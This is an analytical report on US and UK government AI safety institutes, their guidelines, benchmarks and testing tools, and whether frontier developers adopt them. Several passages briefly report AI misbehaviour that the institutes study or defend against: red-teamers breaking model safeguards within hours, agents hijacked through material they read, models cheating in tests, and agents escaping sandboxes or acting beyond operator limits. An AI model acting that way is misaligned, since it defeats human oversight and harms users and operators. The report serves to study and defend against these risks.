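# Guidelines, testing tools, benchmarks and best practices from government AI safety institutes: what is produced and whether developers change

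## What a government AI safety body is and what it is asked to make

On 1 November 2023, during an international AI safety summit in the United Kingdom, the White House fact sheet *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) announced that the United States was founding an AI Safety Institute. The institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It would produce "guidelines, tools, benchmarks, and best practices" for finding dangerous capabilities in AI systems and reducing the danger. It would also run tests, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its technical guidance would inform regulators considering new rules, such as rules on watermarks for AI-generated content, but the fact sheet did not require companies to use anything the institute produced.

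The British government launched an institute at the same summit, and others followed. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with a similar body by the autumn of 2024: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. It treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as a first wave with a common design. Each is part of government, employs technical specialists, concentrates on the safety of the most advanced AI, and has no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office does much of the same work but is also a regulator. The UK institute was given about £100 million until 2030, and the American one $10 million for 2024/25. The US body has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

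An institute like this cannot give orders to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its products can reduce risk only if a developer chooses to use them or someone else, perhaps a legislator or a large customer, insists on it.

### The four products, with one risk as the example

The White House did not define its four products, and people often use the terms loosely. An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a person with bad intentions and little training asks a chatbot for help making a chemical weapon. Both governments have had this kind of misuse in mind throughout. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists help with developing chemical weapons among the possible misuses of AI. The US centre's current official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation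 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists chemical weapons, cybersecurity and biosecurity as "demonstrable" risks to test for.

A guideline is a published document that sets out what developers or testers should do and why, without legal force of its own. For the chemical case, it might recommend that a company work out in advance who could misuse the model and how, decide how much help would be too much, test for that much help, and hold back the release until the safeguards are good enough. The US institute published a first draft along these lines in July 2024. According to Araujo and colleagues, it covers the main threat profiles, ways to define a risk threshold, and measures against theft of the model. A guideline does not supply the test itself, so a company that accepts the advice to measure dangerous chemical help still has to find a way to measure it.

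A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A chemical benchmark might consist of a few hundred questions written by chemists, with an answer key. Because the questions stay the same, the scores of last year's model and this year's can be compared. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A government can learn from such a figure that models are improving quickly, but not whether a novice with the better model could make anything in a laboratory, or what score would indicate danger. A good answer key for a weapons benchmark would also be dangerous to publish.

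A testing tool is software for running and scoring tests on AI models. For a test made up of chemical questions, it would put each question to the model, record the answer, apply the scoring rule and keep a log for others to check. Users supply the questions, so the same program could also run an arithmetic test. The UK institute has released an open-source testing tool called Inspect. Such tools save labour and let two teams run the same test in the same way.

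A best practice is a way of working that informed practitioners currently recommend, often before there is proof that it works. One candidate for the chemical case is to have people who did not build the model grade its answers. Another is to give two groups of volunteers a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, one group with the model and the other with only a search engine, and compare their results. The difference is called uplift, and it reflects the real worry more closely than an exam score does. A best-practice document collects such advice and explains how to follow it.

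Not all the practices that institutes call "best" are established. In February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute wrote that safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice". Two years later the US centre published a draft on running automated benchmarks. NIST's notice of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the contents as "preliminary best practices" and invites readers to say which are established and which are only emerging. There is no clear line between best-practice documents and guidelines, and most of the institutes' documents mix the two. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at a Washington research organisation, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, described the July 2024 misuse guideline as seven objectives and 21 best practices.

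### Why NIST

NIST, founded in 1901, is the national measurement institute of the United States. NIST's *General Information* describes it as a "non-regulatory federal agency" that works on measurement science, standards and technology. A 1995 act also made it responsible for coordinating the government's work on technical standards with that of the private sector, but the Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System* notes that NIST has no control over what other agencies do about standards. The United States leaves most standards to industry, and NIST supplies the measurements and brings the parties together.

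That suited what the White House wanted in 2023. In the CSIS interview, Kelly gave two reasons for the arrangement. NIST already had the scientists, so research, testing and guidance could inform one another. And AI was changing so fast that the institute had to be nimble, which she said was why it was not a regulator. She also thought companies had an incentive to get safety right, because an accident would hold back the whole industry. A consortium of 280 companies, universities and civil society groups would help with the drafting.

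This is partly right, but if companies already have the incentive, they would have done some of what they do after reading a guideline anyway. Depending on the goodwill of the companies it tests also puts an agency in a difficult position. Araujo and colleagues report that critics worry closeness to industry could affect the institutes' impartiality. They also suggest that being part of government has probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since a company that refuses a voluntary request may later face a compulsory one.

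### The AI Risk Management Framework

The White House asked the institute for products that would put into practice an existing document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Congress had called for the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST published it in January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. It is voluntary and meant for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, from frontier developers to firms that buy software to sort job applications.

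The Framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. NIST groups its advice on handling risk under four functions, which it divides into 19 categories and then into 72 short statements of what a well-run organisation has in place.

- Govern covers policies, training and responsibility. Senior executives answer for decisions about risk. In the chemical case, a named person would own the decision to release the model.
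- Map covers context: what the system is for, who will use it, and whom it could hurt. By the end of this work the organisation should know enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead at all. A developer would record here that a general chatbot can reach people who want to poison others.
- Measure covers testing, before release and regularly afterwards. The organisation picks its methods, starts with the most significant risks, brings in people other than the front-line developers, and writes down whatever it cannot measure. A chemical benchmark or an uplift study belongs here.
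- Manage covers the response. The organisation ranks the risks and then mitigates, transfers, avoids or accepts each of them, and it keeps a means of switching the system off. The developer might add a filter for chemical requests, restrict access, or drop the release.

NIST says that this is not a checklist and that users may pick the parts that suit them. It also does not set a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. In the chemical example, a company could work through all 72 statements in good faith, decide that some help to would-be poisoners was tolerable, and still have followed the Framework. In one firm passage, the Framework states that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them, but it leaves the organisation to judge whether they are present.

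NIST also writes that using the Framework will not by itself create the accountability, culture or incentives that risk management needs, and that the field lacks agreed methods for measuring AI risk. The Framework tells organisations to measure that risk, and the institute's four products were meant to provide the methods. NIST is now revising the Framework.

### The British start from testing

According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK institute's first task was to set up ways to test new models before launch, so that developers would not be "marking their own homework". The founding paper puts evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) first among the institute's three core functions, ahead of research and information exchange. In that paper, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that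 outsiders could not verify companies' tests of their own models, and that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge.

Early on, the UK AI Safety Institute used four kinds of test: automated question sets, red-teaming by experts, uplift studies, and trials of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Before the 2023 summit, it worked with an outside firm and found that users could break a language model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and in a couple of hours with more sophisticated methods.

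Like its American counterpart, the UK institute is not a regulator. It does not certify systems as "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. NIST publishes general documents for everyone, whereas the UK institute gives developers test results on their own models. Those results may never become public, because the institute publishes only a selection and keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. The two bodies have since become more alike, as the US centre now leads evaluations too and the UK institute gives away software and writes guidance.

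### From a document to less harm

For a voluntary document to make anyone safer, several things have to happen in turn, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The institute publishes the document. The evidence is the text itself, with its date and its status as a draft or a final version.
2. People at a frontier developer read it. Comments that the company sends in on a draft would show this, as would a citation in its own papers. Download counts would not, because they do not identify the reader.
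3. The company adopts it, by committing itself in a policy or an internal rule to do what the document recommends. The best evidence is wording in the policy that matches the document and was missing from the policy before.
4. Staff change what they do. One would want records from before and after, such as a chemical test that the company never ran on its old models and does run on the new one, and some reason to think it would not have started anyway.
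5. The model or its safeguards change. Outside testers might find that the new version refuses a request that the old one answered.
6. The change prevents harm. Somebody who would have made a weapon with the model's help fails, or gives up.

If each step after publication had a 70% chance of success, given that the previous step succeeded, about one document in six would reach the end of this chain. The 70% figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real rates. Some outputs don't have to go through every step, though. A test result given directly to a developer skips the reading and adoption steps and can affect safeguards directly. Where a law requires companies to follow a guideline, adoption is no longer voluntary.

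Evaluators call such a chain a theory of change. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, sketches one for formal AI standards, which recognised standards bodies approve by consensus. Agency guidelines are not formal standards, but much of the same reasoning applies to them. Lane points out that a standard may go unadopted because nobody has heard of it or because it does not fit its purpose. Better publicity could fix only the first problem, but the two look the same from outside.

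Lane also wants a comparison group, so that an evaluator can separate the effect of a standard from everything else happening in AI at the time. This is very hard to arrange for frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and a public guideline is available to all of them on the same day. They are also responding to customers, competitors, lawsuits and their own researchers. In 2023 NIST left evaluating its Framework's effectiveness to future work. Three years later, Lane still found no formal or shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust.

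The last step is the hardest to observe. Chemical attacks are so rare that ten years without one would be almost no evidence that a guideline worked. The practical substitute is an uplift study, which can at least show whether people get less help with dangerous tasks from a model when its safeguards are on than when they are off. The method for these studies is still unsettled, and NIST has a draft on the subject open for comment until 22 February 2027.

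## The official record: what was ordered and what was published

Publication is the first step towards a document reducing harm, and the easiest to check, because governments put both their orders and their products on the public record. The US centre has received five sets of instructions in three years, from two administrations that wanted different things from it.

### Five mandates for the US centre

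President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023, two days before the White House announced the institute. The order gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), a companion to its guidance on secure software, and guidelines for red-teaming. NIST also had to start an initiative on benchmarks and guidance for auditing what AI systems can do, and to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to make testing environments available.

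The 270-day deadline fell on 26 July 2024, and NIST published that day. The law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) lists three guidance documents finalised from earlier drafts, including the generative AI companion, and two new items. The new items were the first draft of the misuse guideline, NIST AI 800-1, and Dioptra, free software for measuring how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. NIST had already launched two evaluation programmes that spring: ARIA, which looks at AI systems in realistic use, and GenAI, a series of challenges for generative models. In its own list of work done under the order, NIST puts the 800-1 draft under both the evaluation guidance and the red-teaming guidelines. This classification is generous, since 800-1 is about managing misuse risk as a whole and is not a red-teaming manual.

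The second mandate came before that deadline, on 21 May 2024, when the Commerce Secretary adopted a strategic vision for the institute. The Department of Commerce based it on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The vision named the gaps to fill, such as the lack of standard metrics for the most advanced models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI)*, the institute would test advanced models, write guidelines for assessing and reducing risk, and do technical research.

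President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, now marks it as defunct. In June 2025 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and issued a new mission statement. NIST still lists the centre's tasks on its official page, now with "SI" in place of "AI". There are six:

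- develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks
- assess American and rival systems, the uptake of foreign ones, and the state of international competition
- look for vulnerabilities, back doors and foreign influence in rivals' systems
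- coordinate testing with other agencies, including the intelligence services
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology

The word "safety" appears in none of them.

The fourth mandate, the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, has more than 90 recommended actions, over 25 of which name NIST. NIST (2026) described the White House's requests in a briefing for its advisory committee in March 2026. On measurement, the White House wanted NIST to advance the science of evaluating AI, keep national security tests up to date, write guidelines so that federal agencies can run their own evaluations, and consider turning an existing deepfake programme into a guideline and a benchmark. It also wanted NIST to help create security standards for AI data centres. Its openly political requests were for evaluations of Chinese models for alignment with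 Communist Party talking points, and for a revised Risk Management Framework with no references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, or climate change.

Trump announced the term "Super Intelligence" to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. A week later he ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", and CAISI became CAISSI. Hendrix traces the episode in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026). In practice, the change mostly makes the products harder to track, since new drafts have numbers such as SP 2400-801, while older ones had numbers beginning with NIST AI 800.

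In a separate order in June 2026, the White House set up voluntary government testing within 30 days of a model's release, under a framework it has not published, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*.

### What came out

The table lists the main American products and their status in December 2026. Where a product is linked to the Action Plan, NIST usually made the link itself, and some of the links are loose. For example, the White House asked for guidelines to help federal agencies run evaluations. NIST counts its benchmark draft (800-2) towards that request, although it wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at companies and independent testers.

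| Product | Origin | Date and status | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Executive Order 14110 | Final, July 2024 | Organisations that build or use generative AI |
| Misuse guideline (AI 800-1) | Executive Order 14110 | Second draft, January 2025; no final version | Developers of foundation models |
| Dioptra (software) | Executive Order 14110 | Released July 2024 | Developers and users of AI systems |
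| ARIA and GenAI (evaluation programmes) | Executive Order 14110 | Launched spring 2024; active in March 2026 | Organisations that test their systems |
| Benchmark practices (AI 800-2) | AI Action Plan | Draft, January 2026; no final version | Technical staff who run evaluations |
| Statistical models for evaluation (AI 800-3) | AI Action Plan | Published early 2026 | Evaluators |
| Monitoring of deployed systems (AI 800-4) | AI Action Plan | Published early 2026 | Organisations that run AI systems, and researchers |
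| AI Agent Standards Initiative | CAISI's own announcement | Launched February 2026; agent security guideline unpublished | Standards groups and builders of agents |
| Key practices for incidents | Joint work with two security agencies | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents |
| DualChem (benchmark) | Research agreement with Scale AI | Released October 2026 | Government agencies |
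| Incident management report (IR 8621) | AI Action Plan | Final, November 2026 | Developers, deployers and users of AI |
| Taxonomy of attacks (SP 2400-102) | NIST's cybersecurity programme | Draft, November 2026; comments until 18 December | People who design, deploy, test or govern AI |
| Uplift practices (SP 2400-801) | CAISSI's own series | Draft, November 2026; comments until 22 February 2027 | Evaluators |
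| SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | AI Action Plan | Draft, 9 December 2026 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI |

NIST has not announced that it is withdrawing anything in the table, but the misuse guideline has stalled. In March 2026 the institute's old web page, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), still invited comments on the second draft by a deadline that had passed a year earlier. NIST's AI news list in early December showed no final version of 800-1 or 800-2. It also lacked the data centre standard, the agent security guideline, and a guideline against distillation (training a model on the outputs of somebody else's), all of which NIST had described in March as planned or upcoming.

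A document can also be delayed between approval and publication, when outsiders would not normally notice. According to a note in Lane (2025), *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, NIST approved the paper as a public draft, numbered AI 100-7, in November 2024. NIST had still not published it in June 2025. In 2026 it published what appears to be the same work under a different number and title.

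Two entries contain less so far than their names suggest. One is NIST AI 800-4, which is about monitoring AI systems for failures and misuse after release. NIST based it on practitioner workshops and a systematic literature review, and it describes current practices and the difficulties people run into. It is useful for whoever writes the guideline later, but a company could not adopt it the way it could adopt 800-1.

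NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* described CAISI's concern that people would be slow to adopt agents that they could not trust or that could not work with other software. The initiative had three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents communicate, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST promised guidelines "in the months ahead" and asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. Ten months on, the closest results are the October practices for incidents and the November draft on attacks, which according to NIST (2026) concentrates on agents, but neither is the promised guideline.

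### The other institutes

The UK institute (AISI under both its old and new names), by contrast, releases software and benchmarks when they are ready and improves them afterwards. It published almost a hundred posts between February 2024 and October 2026, and none of them opens a public consultation on a draft. Its founding remit put testing first, and so did its early posts, which covered the testing tool Inspect in April 2024, the first results from testing leading models that May, and joint pre-deployment tests with its US counterpart at the end of the year.

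In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. The institute's research agenda, published that May, expanded its work from testing to also looking for technical solutions to the most serious risks. Since then AISI has released ControlArena, a software library for experiments on keeping AI agents under control, and a benchmark for whether agents can break out of the closed environments they run in. Despite the new name, it has also studied how chatbots inform voters and why models flatter their users. It did not set out at length what technical best practice for frontier developers should cover until an October 2026 post, which is largely a plan for developing the practices with industry.

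Less is documented about the other institutes. According to Araujo and colleagues, Japan set up its institute in February 2024 under the government's science and technology council, to run evaluations and help develop standards. Singapore gave the role to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, and in 2024 there was too little information to tell whether the centre did the same kind of work. The EU AI Office, which started in early 2024, has much more power because it enforces the EU's AI Act as well as testing models. Its main product for frontier developers is a code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

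Official figures on money and staff are mostly from 2024 and cover different periods. Araujo and colleagues give €46.5 million for setting up the EU AI Office, C$50 million for Canada's institute, and $37 million in 2022 for Singapore's centre; the amounts for Japan and France were unclear. The American institute had around a dozen staff on its $10 million, which is very few people for the tasks the White House had set out, even with help from the rest of NIST. AISI reported a technical team of more than 30 in May 2024, and its £100 million, spread over the years to 2030, comes to roughly £15 million a year.

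### How a document is made, and how long it takes

NIST writes most of its guidance in public, in five stages, though it sometimes skips or repeats one.

1. It may begin with a request for information, a published list of questions that anyone can answer. The one on agent security drew about 400 replies.
2. Staff write an initial public draft, often with the help of workshops and of what they have learned from testing models.
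3. A comment period follows. For the recent drafts it has ranged from 39 days for the taxonomy of attacks to 90 for the uplift practices.
4. Staff revise the text, and if the changes are large they publish a second draft and ask for comments again.
5. NIST issues the final text.

The comments show which companies read a draft closely enough to argue with it. People could file comments on 800-1 in a public docket, but for 800-2 NIST asked for comments by email and said it did not plan to publish them.

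The misuse guideline has been through the first four stages. The first draft came out 270 days after Biden's order. Comments were open for 45 days, and staff then took 128 days to revise the draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports input from more than 70 experts and lists the changes, including new appendices on chemical, biological and cyber risks. The second draft came out on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president, and comments closed on 15 March. Nothing has come out since. A public tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, still listed the status as "processing consultation" in December 2025. By December 2026, more than 37 months had passed since the order and more than 20 since comments closed.

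CAISI published the draft benchmark document later, on 30 January 2026, and took comments for 60 days. By early December, more than eight months after the comment period closed, it had not published a final version.

AISI's test reports give a rough idea of how quickly new models appeared in the meantime. AISI reported on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, on GPT-5.5 around the start of May 2026, and on GPT-6 Astra about five months later, on 28 September 2026. Its reports on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were also four to five months apart. These are report dates, not release dates, and models came more slowly in 2024. Still, at a generation every five months, the benchmark draft has been out for about two generations. The second draft of the misuse guideline, 800-1, has been out for more than four, and the last people to comment on it did so with models like o1 in mind.

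The delay matters less for general advice, such as estimating the risk before releasing a model, which will still be good advice in 2030. Lists of suitable tests go out of date much sooner, and benchmarks go out of date fastest. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, announced its agreement with the US institute in February 2025. Their first joint benchmark, 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, came out 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). By then Scale had run about 30 frontier models on it, and the best got about two thirds of the questions right, so the test was at least not too easy when it was published.

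Drafts and final texts are equally voluntary, and developers have been able to follow the draft of 800-1 since July 2024. But a draft is awkward for legislators or large customers to cite in laws or contracts because the wording may change, and a company that would rather not follow it can easily use its draft status as an excuse.

NIST can go faster. It finished the generative AI companion within the order's 270 days, and the firm deadline helped. In October 2026 it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, written with the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The document came out as version 1.0, and NIST's news list shows no earlier draft. The agencies built on existing cybersecurity guidance and wrote that they expected new technical solutions to keep changing the details, which is a sensible way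 to publish early in a field that is still developing.

### The argument over the 2025 change of mission

Critics of the June 2025 statement say the government narrowed the safety institute's focus to national security and competition with China. The statement's defenders say the name and rhetoric changed but the testing and measurement continued.

The mandates support the critics. All three goals in the 2024 vision were about AI safety. In its March 2026 briefing, CAISI gave five areas of focus:

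- the spread of AI through the US economy
- an international environment that favours American AI
- competition with China
- secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

CAISI's publications have shifted too. At the end of 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published test results on American models, from Anthropic and OpenAI. The model assessments in NIST's 2026 news list cover Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI still tests American models, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But outsiders see much less of the results.

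The defenders can also point to a good deal of work that would have fit in at the old institute. Documents 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4, which all appeared after the change, are about measurement. CAISI built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and used it to test whether attackers can hijack an AI agent through the material it reads. It also built a system that searches automatically for stronger attacks, because standard security benchmarks tend to make models look more robust than they are. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* has posts on red-teaming competitions and on models that cheat in tests.

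The October 2026 practices are harder for the critics to explain. They deal with what the three agencies call a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets past its operator's limits. The advice includes giving agents only the access they need, building ways to shut them down quickly, and reporting incidents to the government. In 2023 people would have called this AI safety. It is arguably closer to the core of the subject than 800-1, which covers deliberate misuse by people.

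Part of the narrowing also predates the new name. In March 2025, three months before the change, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, objected that the second draft of 800-1 did nothing to help developers prevent bias in their models or unlawful discrimination (CDT 2025). In 2024, Araujo and colleagues had already noted similar criticism of the first institutes, alongside the opposite complaint that they neglected innovation and national competitiveness. The Biden institute had itself chosen to concentrate on misuse, and its successor kept chemical, biological and cyber risks on the list.

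The defenders are right about measurement, and the critics are right about the aims and social harms, but neither account quite fits what happened to the guidelines. Since the start of 2025 the US centre has finished research reports, a benchmark and one set of practices for incidents, but not the document that advises developers when to hold a model back because people might misuse it. NIST has not given a reason. The dates make the change of administration the obvious explanation, but a small staff with new priorities could also have left the guideline unfinished without anyone deciding to drop it.

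The Risk Management Framework will be a better test of political influence, because the White House specified which subjects it wanted removed. NIST (2026) released the draft of version 2.0 for public comment on 9 December, so readers can now compare it with the 2023 text.

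## The guidelines: what they tell developers to do

NIST AI 800-1, the misuse guideline that stalled in 2025, is also the US centre's most detailed advice to frontier developers. No final version exists, so companies that want to follow it must use the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products can build on. "Dual-use" means that it is, or could easily become, very good at tasks that threaten public safety. The draft covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents. Examples of misuse include making weapons, attacking computer systems, and producing sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented.

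The draft has seven objectives, divided into 20 practices. For each practice, the institute makes recommendations and lists records that would show an outsider what the company did. A company may use other practices instead, ideally with a written explanation of why they work at least as well.

### One company, one model

Suppose a company sells a chatbot and plans a much larger successor, and its staff apply the draft guidelines to the risk of chemical weapons.

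The guidelines' first objective is to identify the risk, which developers should start doing before training. They can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they forecast its abilities from "proxy models", similar models that are already in use. They collect these models' test results, reports of misuse, and evidence of how well the safeguards worked. If a weaker model already gives dangerous help, the new one probably will too.

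Developers use the forecast to write threat profiles. Each profile describes an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, the tasks where the model would help, and the resulting harm. The chemical and biological appendix suggests three kinds of attacker outside governments: an organised violent group, a trained scientist acting alone, and a person or small group with little expertise. It also divides the barriers they face into technical, operational and motivational ones. A chatbot can coach a novice through a laboratory procedure and make the project seem more manageable, but the novice would still have to get access to a laboratory.

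For each profile, the staff estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. They count only the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond the help attackers can already get elsewhere. The company decides which attackers go on the list and when the list is complete, although it should record its reasons. The appendix recommends asking government agencies for information about real threats, which a software company is unlikely to have.

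The second objective is to plan how to manage every worrying ability. Staff choose safeguards in advance and set out the evidence that these will be enough. They also plan the time and people they will need, and what to do if the tests go badly. They should consider the risk in light of the organisation's own risk tolerance, but the draft does not suggest a level. Setting that level is the most important decision the draft leaves to the company, because the later decision to release the model depends on it.

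The third objective, protecting the model from theft, applies only "if necessary", and the company decides whether it is. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the company's filters. The draft recommends limiting which employees can reach the weights and perhaps requiring two people to approve access. It also sets a firm rule that if a model's safety depends on keeping it secret, the company should not develop it until the security is good enough. But under the appendix, a company may not need the strongest security unless its threat assessment includes sophisticated attackers with large resources. A company that left such attackers out of its assessment could therefore justify spending less on security.

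Under the fourth objective, the company tests the model. Staff can begin with quick tests, such as several hundred questions with an answer key, which may be enough to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the result is worrying or unclear, they move on to slower tests: practical tasks that experts mark, open-ended questioning by experts, and uplift studies. They should also try to get the best performance out of the model, since an attacker would.

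An invented example shows how much developers still have to judge for themselves. The company gives 80 novices a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure. Of the 40 who have the model, 12 succeed, compared with 6 of the 40 who have only a search engine. The difference is 15 percentage points, but because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 33 points. The model might not help, or it might triple a novice's chances of success. The appendix recommends samples large enough to rule out a worrying effect, a close look at the few participants who did unusually well, and caution when different tests disagree, but the company has to decide how large an effect would be worrying.

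The appendix also suggests a cheaper method, which is to compare the new model with one that somebody else has already studied in a laboratory. In its example, the older model gave real help with making a virus and the new model does much worse on questions about laboratory work, so the developer might conclude that the new model's risk is manageable. The example is weak because the new model could score much lower than the older one and still be dangerous.

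A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. It should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and the company should compare the team's skill, time and resources with those of a real attacker. If the team has less of any of these, the company can make the team's task easier to compensate.

The fifth objective covers the release. The company should estimate the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. If it can't manage that risk adequately, it should "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed". It could add safeguards, spend longer on the estimate, or release the model to fewer people. For chemistry and biology, the appendix suggests tiers of access. A user who wants help with a literature review might only have to prove who they are. One who wants help with laboratory problems might also have to show that they work for a research institution.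 Hardly anyone would get help with spreading a toxic agent or evading suppliers' checks.

The company should record why it judged the risk acceptable. After the hypothetical study above, it could release the model to everyone, restrict its chemistry capabilities to verified laboratories, or wait for a larger study. It could probably defend any of the three under the draft, because it ultimately compares the risk with a tolerance it set itself.

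The last two objectives mostly apply after release. Under them, the company monitors use with automated systems and human reviewers, prepares for incidents, and pays outsiders who find flaws. If people can download the weights, most of this becomes much harder, because the company cannot see how they use the model or take it back. The draft therefore suggests trying such a model out as an online service first. The company also publishes a report with each major version and sends reports of misuse to incident databases and other developers, though it decides which kinds of incident to report.

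### Why cyber misuse needs different advice

The cyber appendix relies more on direct tests, because testers can let a model attack a real computer system in an isolated network but can't safely ask it to help make a nerve agent. The appendix also shows one way to quantify marginal risk.

The method starts with B, the amount a type of attack already costs each year. A model could raise this cost by automating work, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or helping people who previously lacked the skill. In the institute's example, a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many attempts. Expected harm rises from B to 1.25B, so the marginal risk is 0.25B. For a type of attack that costs $4 billion a year, the marginal risk would be $1 billion a year.

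The institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be this simple. The increase may be smaller because the extra targets are harder to break into, or larger because cheap attacks attract more attackers. But even a rough calculation has an advantage over a label such as "moderate risk", because a critic can see which assumption to dispute.

Safeguards are harder to design for cyber misuse, because a programmer trying to fix a flaw and a criminal trying to exploit it may send a model the same request. Refusing both would hurt defenders. The appendix suggests giving verified defenders early access to a strong model so that they can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. It also notes that organisations are often slow to install patches and that many old systems can no longer receive them.

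### What changed between the two drafts

The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), was shorter and in several places firmer.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to the model's abilities and consider the company's risk tolerance |
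| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Consider independence as one factor among several |
| Release | Release only if the risk is adequately managed; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | If the risk can't be adequately managed, decide whether to modify or delay |
| Recipients of detailed records | Independent people with the power to expose failings | Other developers, deployers and companies in the supply chain |
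| Bias and discrimination | Named as outside the scope | Not named; a general note that some risks are outside the scope |
| Other organisations | Mentioned only briefly | Advice for eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |
| Chemical, biological and cyber risks | No separate guidance | Two long appendices |

Some of the changes match requests from people who commented on the first draft. The most detailed comments came from Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, whose response has the same title as the draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They supported the project but thought developers would struggle to tell whether the draft applied to them. They estimated that at least 180 published models met the clear parts of its definition, such as size. The definition was unclear about how well a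 model had to perform at dangerous tasks, and they thought few models, if any, yet posed serious risks.

They proposed stricter requirements for companies whose models were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Developers above the threshold would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Developers below it could follow a lighter version of the guideline. The second draft does allow for a developer's size and resources, and it recommends measures in proportion to the risk. But it includes neither the threshold nor the safety case, so each company still decides how much of the guideline applies to it.

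NIST took only half of the advice on thresholds from Schuett and colleagues, who argued that estimates of the probability of harm were too unreliable to base release decisions on. They preferred capability thresholds: if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company may not release it until adequate safeguards are in place. The second draft connects abilities to safeguards but drops the instruction to set thresholds. A company that followed the first draft would at least have had to write down what it considered unacceptable before it saw the results.

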